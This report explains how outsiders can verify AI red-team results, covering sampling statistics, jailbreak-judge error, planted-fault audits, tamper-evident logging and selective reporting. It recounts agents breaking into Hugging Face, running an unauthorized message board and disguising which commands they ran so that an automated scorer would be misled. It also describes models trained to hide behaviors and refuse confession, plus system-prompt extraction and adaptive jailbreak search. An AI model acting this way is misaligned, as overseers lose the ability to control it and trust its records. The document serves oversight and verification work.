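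METR reviewed OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released the model in 2025. Anyone can download the model's weights and train it further, so OpenAI tried to do what a malicious actor might do and trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes these experiments. According to OpenAI's model card, an internal advisory group reviewed the testing and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability, a danger level in the company's own safety framework.

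According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it because the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organizations outside the major AI companies have. This is plausible, but without repeating the experiments, the reviewers could not find out whether another team could have made the model more dangerous.

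According to METR (2025), OpenAI initially shared an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of evaluations. The transcripts and the preliminary results came from a different model, o4-mini. METR and other reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI set the scope, asking for recommendations relevant to catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's capabilities overall or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

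METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In one, it asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology evaluations on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten the expert baseline, so a model's score on it could matter a lot. OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version because the earlier version had overstated their performance. OpenAI counts nine of the recommendations as adopted, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight.

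METR considered five of the urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth only partly addressed. The sixth was to provide clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first described a holistic process, and later told METR that it had internal thresholds, fixed in advance, for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for fixing them. METR could therefore say that OpenAI had improved its measurements, but it couldn't check the results against the thresholds.

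METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI says that it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on results. METR reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published one, which would have been direct evidence of what changed after the review.

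The review gives some support to the sixth claim, that the results justify the safety conclusion, but much less to the claims about which model OpenAI tested and whether the results were complete.

### Re-scoring a sample

A verifier with the full transcripts can check the scores. Reading all 2,000 would be slow, but a random sample is often enough. If a share *p* of the scores is wrong, *n* randomly drawn transcripts all have correct scores with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the verifier catches at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of catching an error, the verifier needs 59 transcripts if 5% of the scores are wrong, and 299 if 1% are wrong.

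A 1% scoring error rate matters a lot in this test because most attempts failed. If 1% of the 1,960 attempts scored as failures were actually successes, the firm missed about 20 successes. Adding them to the 40 it reported makes 60, which raises the success rate from 2% to 3%. The buyer's contract required a rate below 3%, so the model would no longer pass.

The verifier should probably read all 40 reported successes, since there are so few, and draw the random sample from the failures. A sample of 59 from all 2,000 replies would contain only about one success.

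Suppose the verifier reads 299 of the attempts scored as failures and finds every score correct. It can then say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the failures were scored wrongly. That still allows for almost 20 missed successes, so the model only just passes. To bring the highest plausible success rate down to 2.5%, the verifier would have to read about 600 failures and again find no errors.

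If the verifier finds three errors in the 299, its best estimate is that 1% are wrong, with a 95% range of about 0.2% to 2.9%. Between 4 and 57 successes could therefore be missing, so the real rate could be from 2.2% to 4.9%. I would expect a careful verifier to then ask the firm to score everything again.

The formula works only if the verifier chooses the transcripts at random, after the firm has handed over the record. A verifier that instead picks six requests and reads all ten attempts at each doesn't have to learn the details of dozens of requests, but if all the errors are in 5% of the requests, it has only about a 27% chance of seeing one in those 60 transcripts.

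### What would zero successes show?

The 0.15% bound for a test with no successes comes from the same formula. If a kind of attack succeeds with probability *q*, then 2,000 independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)^2000, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.15%. If the real rate were higher, the firm would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a success.

The attempts in this test might not be independent, because the firm tried each of 200 requests ten times. If the model responds the same way to all ten tries at a request, the firm has in effect made 200 observations, and the upper bound rises to about 1.5%.

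The bound also covers only attempts drawn in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that a threat model must define. The threat model specifies what counts as success, the distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If any of these changes, the old rate no longer estimates the relevant probability.

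A test result may not hold against an attacker who adapts. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the model's safeguards. A firm that tries 2,000 wordings at random has about an 82% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who keeps refining whatever gets a partial answer may find one within days, and it might then work nearly every time. The Forum warns that even expert teams might miss new methods, and that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after deployment.

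### How far can a verifier trust an automated judge?

Testing firms often use automated judges to score replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four of them with human labels on 596 replies from HarmBench, a public collection for testing attacks on language models. One judge was a classifier trained for this job, and the others were general chat models with short instructions. In the table, precision is the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flagged. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

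| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Resulting attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The replies are the same in every row, so a developer could report 3% or 53% depending on the judge. Gao used small models and did not tune their instructions, so a firm with a better judge should get closer to the human figure, but it would need to show that it had. If the firm's judge caught 65% of real successes and had no false positives, its 40 reported successes would imply about 62 real ones, or 3.1%. If it caught only 17.4%, there would be about 230, or 11.5%. A verifier who read 59 random failures from the 17.4% judge would almost certainly notice that it was missing successes.

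In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) studied false alarms. They attacked four open models with five methods, kept the replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. The researchers then tried four other judges on a balanced subset, and these did little better than chance on average.

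The researchers left out the easy refusals, which probably makes judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test. Nobody labeled the replies that the first judge rated safe, so the results also don't measure how often judges miss successful attacks.

Both studies included the HarmBench classifier. In Gao's study, it agreed with people on 90% of the replies, which came from the set that HarmBench's creators used to validate it. In Schwinn and colleagues' data, its accuracy fell as low as 45% for one combination of model and attack. A judge's published accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy on a new test, so the verifier should measure the judge's accuracy on the firm's own transcripts.

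Using several judges doesn't reliably help. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous but still disagreed with people. Human readers also make mistakes. When the researchers reviewed 90 labeling assignments from outside workers, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful. Disagreement on 5% of 1,960 failures would affect 98 replies, more than twice the number of reported successes. The verifier needs a written rule for borderline replies, and preferably two people to apply it.

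Scoring errors can also ruin comparisons. Suppose the previous version of the chat model had a rate of 4% over 2,000 attempts, and the new one has 2%. Chance alone would rarely produce that gap, but a change of judge easily could. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such cases to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a mismatch that adding patients wouldn't fix. They say two rates are comparable if they estimate quantities worth comparing and both are valid measurements of those quantities.

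The number of tries also matters, because each try gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. Best-of-N, an attack that makes many small changes to a request and keeps the most promising reply, made up to 10,000 tries per request in the study by Schwinn and colleagues. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

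### Reconstructing events from the developer's records

All of this assumes that the transcripts are genuine and that the verifier has the right ones. Outside investigators faced both problems after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

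The reviewers read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from a board that the agents had set up without permission, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or send prompts to the main model involved. OpenAI chose the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing the problem were out of scope.

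The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. After this, they concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly. A verifier who receives a set of transcripts should therefore ask who selected them and how.

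To check completeness, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. A verifier could do something similar with the chat model by drawing 100 random entries from the developer's access logs and looking for them in the firm's test record. If all 100 turned up, the verifier could say with 95% confidence that less than about 3% of the logged entries were missing from the test record. This works best if different parties keep the two records, but OpenAI supplied both in the Hugging Face case.

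The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsified commands. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, but this did not cover changes made by the agents.

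There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. It reports that its analysis agents made errors that took some time to notice, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and that it wasn't confident it would have detected deliberate deception by them. This seems like a serious weakness, although METR says the work would have been infeasible in the time available without the agents.

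METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where METR says so. METR also admits that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. It says this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

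OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the METR and Redwood assessment informed the company's own analysis, and that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. METR had not seen the report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the investigation's scope, although readers could take these statements to mean that METR had checked the report.

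### Watching and repeating part of the test

A verifier that attends part of a test can keep its own record of what happened there. It can choose a few sessions without notice and copy the transcripts as the testers produce them. When the final record arrives, it can check whether anyone has changed or dropped those transcripts.

Watching a test gives good evidence of when it took place, who did it and whether they followed the protocol, but only for the sessions the verifier attended. Testers may take more care when someone is watching, and an observer can't tell from the screen which model is answering. The verifier also has to arrange to attend beforehand, so a buyer who first hears about the March test in June can't use this method.

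A verifier can still repeat part of the test in June if the developer has kept the March version. The Forum calls this replication testing. It says assessors need a nearly identical model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, but often can't get them. Assessors usually repeat only the results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold.

A small random repeat is a fairly imprecise check on the overall success rate. If the verifier repeats 200 of the 2,000 attempts and the real rate is 2%, it should expect four successes, though anything from one to eight would be unremarkable. A real rate of 8% would produce nine or more about 98% of the time, so the verifier would probably notice. A real rate of 3% would produce between one and eight about 85% of the time, so the verifier would usually have no reason to object.

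Repeating the 40 successes is a better way to find out whether they happened. The verifier should try each one several times, because language models don't always give the same answer. If an attack works 30% of the time, a single repeat will usually fail, but ten repeats will produce at least one success about 97% of the time. If most of the 40 never work again, the verifier may have a different model or settings, or the firm may have scored harmless replies as successes.

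The verifier is still checking the firm's test as long as it follows the firm's protocol. Once it rewrites prompts after the model refuses, it is testing the model and needs the same skills and containment as any other tester. That part of its work would go unverified unless it brought in someone else.

### Planting faults to test the testers

Unlike these checks, planted faults can give a good measure of how much the testers missed. In an "auditing game," one team trains a hidden behavior into a model and another looks for it.

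In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained in each behavior in two ways, from example conversations or from invented documents describing the behavior. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56.

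AI agents did the testing in this experiment. Each could chat with a model and sometimes use an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. Another language model decided whether any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tools.

With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools for looking inside the target generally helped less.

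These averages combine very different results for different faults. With ordinary chat, the agent found a behavior related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Results also varied with the training method. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on invented documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing.

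A verifier should therefore be wary of a single detection rate, because a mediocre firm will look excellent if the planted faults are easy to find. The reported rates are also generous because they allow ten guesses, and a client would not be impressed by a human firm that reported nine imaginary faults along with one real one.

Even a rough detection rate helps a buyer interpret a test that found nothing. A buyer who put the chance of a serious hidden fault at 50% before the test should lower it only to about 39% if the tester's detection rate is 35.5%, and to about 30% if it is 58%.

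Measuring a particular firm's detection rate takes many planted faults. If a firm finds nine out of ten, its long-run rate could still be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Building dozens of altered models for every firm would be expensive, so it makes sense for verifiers to share them, as long as the firms don't learn which faults were planted.

Planting takes much less work when the verifier is checking the scoring, because it doesn't have to send the model any prompts. The verifier can mix 50 replies that it knows to be harmful into the ones the firm is about to score, then count how many the firm catches. If the firm catches only 30, the verifier has good reason to doubt the 2% rate.

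## How are test results recorded and published in a verifiable log?

Most of these checks start from the firm's test record, which the firm wrote and keeps on its own computers. Suppose an employee rewrote 20 embarrassing replies in April. A verifier who first opened the record in June would re-score the rewritten replies and find nothing wrong. A verifiable log, an append-only register usually kept by someone other than the tester, makes such changes detectable because outsiders can check whether anyone has altered or deleted its entries. But a log also preserves any errors or omissions in the original record, so the firm first has to record the right information.

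### What belongs in the record

| Field | What to write down | Why a verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, ideally with a hash of its files | To know which model the result describes |
| Configuration | System prompt, temperature, filters, tools | The same model behaves differently under other settings |
| Tester | People and AI agents that wrote or sent attacks | To check independence and skill |
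| Protocol | Version number and hash | To compare the test with the plan |
| Attempts | Every prompt in order, including errors and retries | To recount them |
| Outputs | Complete replies and tool calls | To re-score them |
| Scores | A verdict for each attempt | To trace the total back to its parts |
| Scorer | Person or judge model, with its version and instructions | A different judge can give a very different rate |
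| Times | Start and end of each attempt, in one time zone | To match them with the developer's access logs |
| Exclusions | Whatever the testers left out, why, and when they decided | To see whether the exclusions flattered the result |

The configuration is probably the hardest field to fill in. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system for recording AI agents' work, lists parts of an agent that can change independently, including model weights, prompts, tools, retrieved documents and the software environment. Any of them could be responsible if the agent does something wrong. In testing, the system recorded every expected call to a model or tool, but its records of the ten test scenarios were only about 65% complete because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event.

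A common format would let verifiers use the same software on different firms' records. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one for conversations with AI agents. It labels each entry as a user message, a reply, a tool call, a tool's result, a piece of reasoning or a system event, and marks its contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. Entries can link to the entries they follow, so a reader can reconstruct a conversation that branched. The format also separates the time of the conversation from the record's creation time. A testing firm would have to add its own fields for the protocol, scores and exclusions, which the format allows. The proposal was an early draft, due to expire at the end of August 2026 unless a newer version replaced it.

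### A ledger of 363 models

In the red-teaming study *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) hid a code in the system prompts of 363 language models. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, tried to talk each model into revealing the code. The study's software saved every request and reply, with the time, in a database called the ledger. Each conversation has an identifier containing the model's name, the attack technique and the time, so parallel sessions can't get mixed up.

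When a provider refused a request because it had received too many, the researchers' software tried again after 10, 30 and 60 seconds. It logged other failures as errors, never as successes. The success rate depends on whether these errors count as attempts. If 200 of the testing firm's 2,000 attempts had ended in a lost connection, its 40 successes would be 2% of all attempts but 2.2% of those that reached the model.

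The paper gives the status of all 363 models: 296 leaked the code, 50 did not, and the researchers discarded 17 that they couldn't test with text prompts. Readers can therefore calculate that the agent succeeded against 82% of all the models, or 86% of the 346 it could test. The researchers also report that they had already removed 73 batch-processing versions and 19 duplicate names from the catalog, and they list techniques that failed.

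The record is less well protected against tampering. The software stores a hash next to each snapshot of its lists of captured and remaining models, and checks the hash whenever it reads the snapshot. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues acknowledge that this check detects accidental damage and edits by someone who doesn't update the hash. Anyone who can write to the folder could change both a list and its hash.

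The ledger was still private when the researchers submitted their article, and they planned to release it once a journal accepted the paper. Nothing suggests that anyone has changed the ledger, but outsiders will have to trust the researchers about what it contained on 6 October 2026, when they froze their lists. If the researchers had published a hash of the ledger that day, outsiders could have checked this themselves after the release.

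### Why a private chain of hashes isn't enough

A firm can protect its record better with a hash chain, in which the software hashes each entry together with the previous hash. The hash of entry *i* is *h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁), where *r*ᵢ is the entry, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. Changing entry 700 changes its hash and every later one, so a verifier who already holds the last hash can detect the change.

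If no outsider holds the last hash, the firm can change attempt 700 and recompute the 1,301 hashes from there to the end. This takes a laptop a fraction of a second, and the new chain is as consistent as the old one.

The remedy is to anchor the chain by storing its latest hash where the firm can't change it. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) lists an outside signature, a trusted timestamp, storage that can't be overwritten and a public log as ways to do this. The paper rates NeuroSploit, the open-source tool that dos Santos built and studied, as only partly meeting the requirement, because its tests detect altered and removed entries but anchoring still exists only in the design.

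Anchoring also protects only the entries made before it, so a firm that anchors its chain every evening can still rewrite its records of that day's attempts in the afternoon.

More sophisticated log structures still need an anchor. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a tool that logs what AI agents do on a person's own computer. Zhang concedes that someone with full control of the machine could stop the tool, edit the stored entries and rebuild the log. Ordinary monitoring tools give even less protection. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tools for tracing AI agents and found none that made stored traces tamper-evident.

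### One record's path through a log

SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, is a standard architecture for recording signed statements in a log. Birkholz and colleagues wrote it mainly for software supply chains, and they list falsified test results as one of the threats there. The architecture works for statements on any subject, so a red-teaming firm could use it too.

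Suppose the firm in the running example finishes its test and prepares a statement on 9 March. The statement gives the model version, the protocol version, the dates, the 2,000 attempts, the 40 successes and a hash of the full record. SCITT allows a hash to stand in for material too large or sensitive to send. The firm must also identify itself as the issuer and name a subject, here the model version. If other issuers use the same subject name, readers can find everything any of them has registered about that model.

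The firm then signs the statement. Its signature covers the issuer, the subject and the contents, so nobody can later attach the 2% result to another model without invalidating the signature.

The log operator checks the statement's signature against a list of identities it accepts, then applies its registration policy, the rules for what may enter the log. The policy might accept statements from anyone the operator can identify, or it might be stricter and require each statement to include a protocol version. The operator must also register the policy in the log and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the checks. It doesn't have to read the statement's contents, which the firm may encrypt.

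If the statement passes, the operator adds it to the log and returns a receipt. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, a companion standard from April 2026 by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the receipt's format. The firm attaches the receipt to its statement and sends both to the hospital that wants to buy the model.

The hospital can check the receipt without contacting the operator if it already has the operator's public key. It checks the operator's signature and the proof inside the receipt, then the firm's signature on the statement. SCITT lets a relying party skip the firm's signature and trust the operator to have checked it, but there is little reason to skip it because the check takes little computation. A verifier with access to the full record also hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the statement. Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties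 to accept only statements that have a receipt from a log they trust.

In April the firm discovers that it missed 20 successes. It can't edit the March entry, so it registers a new statement with the same issuer and subject. Readers will find both the original 2% and the corrected 3%. The developer could register an objection, and the hospital would have to decide whom to believe.

The receipt shows when the operator registered the statement, which isn't necessarily when the test took place. An entry from 9 March shows that the record existed by then, but the firm could have run the test in January. To show that the record isn't older than its stated date, the firm could copy something unpredictable into it on the first day, such as the log's latest hash. Nobody could have written a record containing that hash before the hash existed. But an old test copied into a new record would pass this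 check, so the developer's access logs are still useful.

### How eight entries fit into one hash

Most such logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
             /                \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
      h12     h34          h56     h78
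     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4       h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The bottom row holds the hashes of the eight entries. Each hash above that row is the hash of the two directly below it, joined together, so *h12* = *H*(*h1* ‖ *h2*). The operator signs the root, which depends on every entry in the tree.

Suppose the firm's statement is entry 6. To prove that it is in the tree, the operator supplies three hashes, *h5*, *h78* and *h1234*. The hospital hashes the statement itself to get *h6*, then does three more calculations:

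1. *H*(*h5* ‖ *h6*) gives *h56*.
2. *H*(*h56* ‖ *h78*) gives *h5678*.
3. *H*(*h1234* ‖ *h5678*) gives the root.

If the result matches the root that the operator signed, entry 6 is in the tree. This is an inclusion proof. To make a different statement pass, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly do. The hospital learns only a few hashes derived from the other seven entries. The example receipt in the SCITT standard likewise uses three hashes to prove that the last entry in a tree of eight is included.

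Proofs grow slowly because each extra hash doubles the number of entries a tree can hold. A tree of 2,000 entries needs at most 11 hashes, since 2¹¹ is 2,048, and at 32 bytes per hash the proof is at most 352 bytes. Zhang measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, in a log of 10,000 entries. A million entries would need 20 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that an operator has only added to the log. Suppose a verifier saved the signed root, *H*(*h1234* ‖ *h56*), when the log had six entries. The log now has eight entries and a new signed root, and the operator supplies the hashes *h1234*, *h56* and *h78*. The verifier uses the first two to recompute the old root and all three to compute the new one, *H*(*h1234* ‖ *H*(*h56* ‖ *h78*)). If both match the signed roots, the first six entries are the same as before.

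If the operator had secretly changed entry 3, then *h3*, *h34* and *h1234* would all have changed. The operator would need the old *h1234* to reproduce the old root and the changed one to reproduce the new root, but the verifier uses the same value in both calculations.

SCITT requires receipts to support inclusion proofs but makes consistency proofs optional, so a relying party that wants consistency proofs should check that the log offers them.

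Keeping such a log takes little computing time. In Beshane (2026), *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, a prototype log of AI policy decisions took 97 milliseconds to build and sign a tree of 100,000 records, and about four microseconds to check one inclusion proof. Making sure each record was safely on disk before issuing a receipt limited the prototype to about 240 records a second. At that speed, the firm could log its 2,000 attempts in less than ten seconds.

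### What if the operator keeps two logs?

An operator can still cheat by showing different readers different logs, which is called equivocation. For example, it shows the hospital a log in which entry 6 reports a 2% success rate, and shows a regulator one in which entry 6 reports 5%. Neither reader can detect this alone, because both logs have valid trees and each reader gets correct inclusion and consistency proofs.

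The hospital and the regulator can compare roots to check whether the log's operator has shown them the same history. If each holds a root for a log of eight entries and the two roots differ, the operator has shown them different histories. The operator signed both roots, so anyone can verify the evidence and the operator can't plausibly deny it.

Hospitals are unlikely to call regulators to compare hashes, so outside witnesses can do it for them. A witness regularly asks the operator for the latest root and a proof that it is consistent with the last root the witness saw. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new root. Relying parties then accept only roots with enough witness signatures. Witnesses don't need to see test results, because they work only with hashes.

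The number of signatures required affects whether the operator can show different histories to different parties. Suppose there are five witnesses, and the hospital and the regulator each require three signatures. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If they required only two signatures each, the operator could show one history to two witnesses and another to two others, and all four could sign honestly.

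The witnesses also have to be independent of the operator and of each other, because signatures from five subsidiaries of the developer would provide little reassurance.

Beshane notes that the prototype lacks outside witnesses, so its operator could show different histories to different clients and be caught only if the clients compared them. The firm can rely less on any one operator by registering its statement with several, since SCITT allows one statement to carry several receipts.

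### The precedent from web certificates

Certificate Transparency already uses public logs of this kind to protect websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the bank. A careless or hacked authority might issue a certificate in the bank's name to a criminal. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, which return signed timestamps that browsers check. According to Zhang, the system now protects billions of certificates.

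Birkholz and colleagues describe SCITT as a generalization of Certificate Transparency. In red-teaming, the testing firm takes the place of the certificate authority, and its signed statements take the place of certificates. Certificate Transparency shows that such logs can work at a far larger scale than red-teaming would require.

A log may not expose false test results as effectively as it exposes false certificates. A bank knows which certificates it requested, so it can search the logs for its name and find any it didn't request. A testing firm could similarly search for statements that someone had registered with its stolen key. But if the firm itself registers an invented result, hardly anyone else would know enough to recognize it as false. The developer might, since its own records would show how many prompts it received, but it may not want to correct a flattering result.

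### Publishing results without publishing the attacks

The firm can't put its full record in a public log, because the record includes 40 working attacks. Instead, it can publish hashes of the record now as commitments and show the contents to selected people later.

An ordinary hash doesn't reliably keep a short text secret. If the firm publishes the hash of one harmful request, someone can hash ten million likely requests and look for a match, which takes a laptop a few seconds. Scores are even easier to guess. If the only possible values are "succeeded" and "failed," a reader needs to hash only two values. Beshane gives the same warning about any field with few possible values.

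The usual solution is a salt, a random string that the firm adds to the text before hashing it. The firm then publishes *H*(salt ‖ text). If the salt is 128 random bits, a reader who guesses the right request still has to find the right salt among about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take around ten billion billion years. The firm keeps the salt secret until a verifier needs to check the commitment, then reveals it together with the text. The salt doesn't let the firm change the text later, because the firm would have to find another salt and text with the same hash.

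Every attempt needs its own salt. If the firm used one salt for all 2,000, revealing it for one attempt would let readers start guessing the other 1,999.

The firm can also arrange the attempts in a separate Merkle tree and put its root in the statement it registers. A verifier can then ask to see only the attempts it wants to re-score. For the random sample of 299 attempts from the previous section, the firm would hand over 299 transcripts with their salts and about 105 kilobytes of proofs. The verifier could confirm that all 299 belonged to the registered record without seeing the rest. The verifier should choose the sample only after the firm has registered the root, because otherwise the firm could alter the chosen transcripts before registering it. Salts matter here too, because the proof for one attempt contains the hash of the attempt next to it.

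Redaction can work in a similar way. If the firm treats each field of an attempt as a separate entry in the tree, it can publish the score, time and technique while replacing the prompt and reply with salted hashes. Readers can still confirm that the visible fields belong to the registered record. They can count the successes themselves, but they can't tell whether a particular reply deserved its score.

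Deciding what to redact is harder than redacting it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric includes a signed attestation that someone has removed a secret, without revealing the secret. After repairs to its rules, the system caught all 14 types of planted credential and left all nine decoys alone. But passwords and access keys often have recognizable formats, while a dangerous chemistry question can look much like a harmless one, so someone with the right expertise would probably have to review the firm's record by hand.

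Many readers will only want a summary. The firm could publish the number of attempts and successes for each type of danger, the judge's measured error rate and the list of exclusions. If the signed summary includes the root of the full record, a verifier with access can check the totals later. For instance, if a summary reports six successes in 400 attempts on biology, the verifier could ask for all 400 and count the successes.

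Anyone who wants to check the prompts and replies themselves needs restricted access. The firm could let verifiers read the record in a secure room, or leave it with an escrow agent. The agent should also hold the salts, because without them nobody can match the contents to the published hashes. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele recommend keeping the record for at least 12 months, although a dispute over a model could easily last longer.

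Even a log of hashes reveals some information. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who compares a log's data with data in related services may be able to work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. If a red-teaming firm registered a dozen statements in one week, competitors might also guess from the dates that its client was about to release a model.

### What does a receipt prove?

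A valid receipt shows that the operator registered the exact statement the reader has. Together with the firm's signature, it also shows who made the statement. Like a hash or a signature, a receipt doesn't show that the statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues write that registration "only proves it was produced by an Issuer."

Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that in NovaFabric, too, whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. An honest firm can also register false evidence unknowingly. OpenAI's agents falsified commands during the attack on Hugging Face, and a log would have preserved those just as it would the real ones.

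A receipt also does not show whether the firm registered all its tests or which model was answering. Hardware-signed results can help identify the model.

Logging makes lying riskier because the testing firm has to commit to one version of events before it knows which transcripts a verifier will ask for, and it can't withdraw that version later. If the developer registers a hash of its access logs at the same time, the two companies would have to agree on any false story in advance, down to the time of each prompt.

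Receipts also depend on the operator's secret key. Anyone who steals the key can issue receipts for statements the operator never registered. Birkholz and colleagues say that the operator can then roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key. Honest statements from the affected period would have to be registered again, so a hospital should keep the statement and the record along with the receipt.

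### Does anyone publish red-team results this way?

There seems to be no public example of an AI company or testing firm registering its red-team results in a verifiable log. The closest case may be Anthropic's public dashboard of software flaws found by its Claude models, which includes a ledger of hash commitments. Anthropic publishes details of the flaws it has disclosed once the disclosure period ends. This approach deals with a similar problem, because a description of an unrepaired flaw is also dangerous to publish. But the ledger covers flaws in other people's software rather than attacks on Claude, and Anthropic doesn't appear to provide inclusion or consistency proofs for it.

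Other examples are prototypes. Zhang, Beshane and Seyedkazemi Ardebili each built a system that records the actions of AI agents or decisions about them. These systems could probably store red-team attempts with some changes, but none of the three papers reports a red-teaming firm using its system.

The standards are also very new, and a log needs an operator, witnesses and relying parties that ask for receipts. A firm that doesn't want to wait for these can get a trusted timestamp for the hash of its record. The timestamp would expose later changes to the record, but it wouldn't give readers a public list of the firm's other statements.

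## Can a developer hide the tests that went badly?

A hospital that checks the receipt for the March test can tell that nobody has changed the firm's statement since, but not whether the developer commissioned nine other tests and registered none of them. The hashes stop matching if a log operator deletes an entry, but they still match if nobody submitted the entry in the first place.

A developer can therefore mislead the hospital with a record in which every line is true, by leaving out whole test campaigns, dropping attempts within a campaign, ending testing once the result looks good, or choosing among testers.

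### Ten campaigns, one report

Suppose each attack on the chat model has a 2% chance of success, and a campaign consists of 100 independent attacks. The probability that a campaign finds no successful attacks is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If the developer runs ten campaigns, the chance that at least one finds none is 1 − (1 − 0.133)^10, or about 76%. The developer can then register that campaign and not disclose the rest, although the ten would typically contain about 20 successful attacks.

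Say the hospital thinks the model is equally likely to fail 2% of attempts or 0.1%. The safer model would pass a single campaign cleanly about 90% of the time. If the developer ran only one campaign and it was clean, the hospital should put the chance that it has the safer model at about 87%. If the developer ran ten and reported the best, the same clean report should leave that chance at only about 57%, because either model would probably have produced at least one clean campaign.

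The developer may not intend to deceive anyone. It might see the early campaigns as practice, or fix the model after each one, so the earlier results describe older versions. The hospital would still want to know that it took ten rounds.

### Misleading with a single campaign

The firm in the running example counted 40 successes in 2,000 attempts, or 2%. Suppose it then reviews those successes and discards 15, some because the connection dropped midway and others because the request was arguably out of scope. The rate falls to 25 in 1,985, or 1.3%. Each exclusion may be defensible, but the firm made it after seeing the result, and it probably didn't look as hard for reasons to discard failed attempts.

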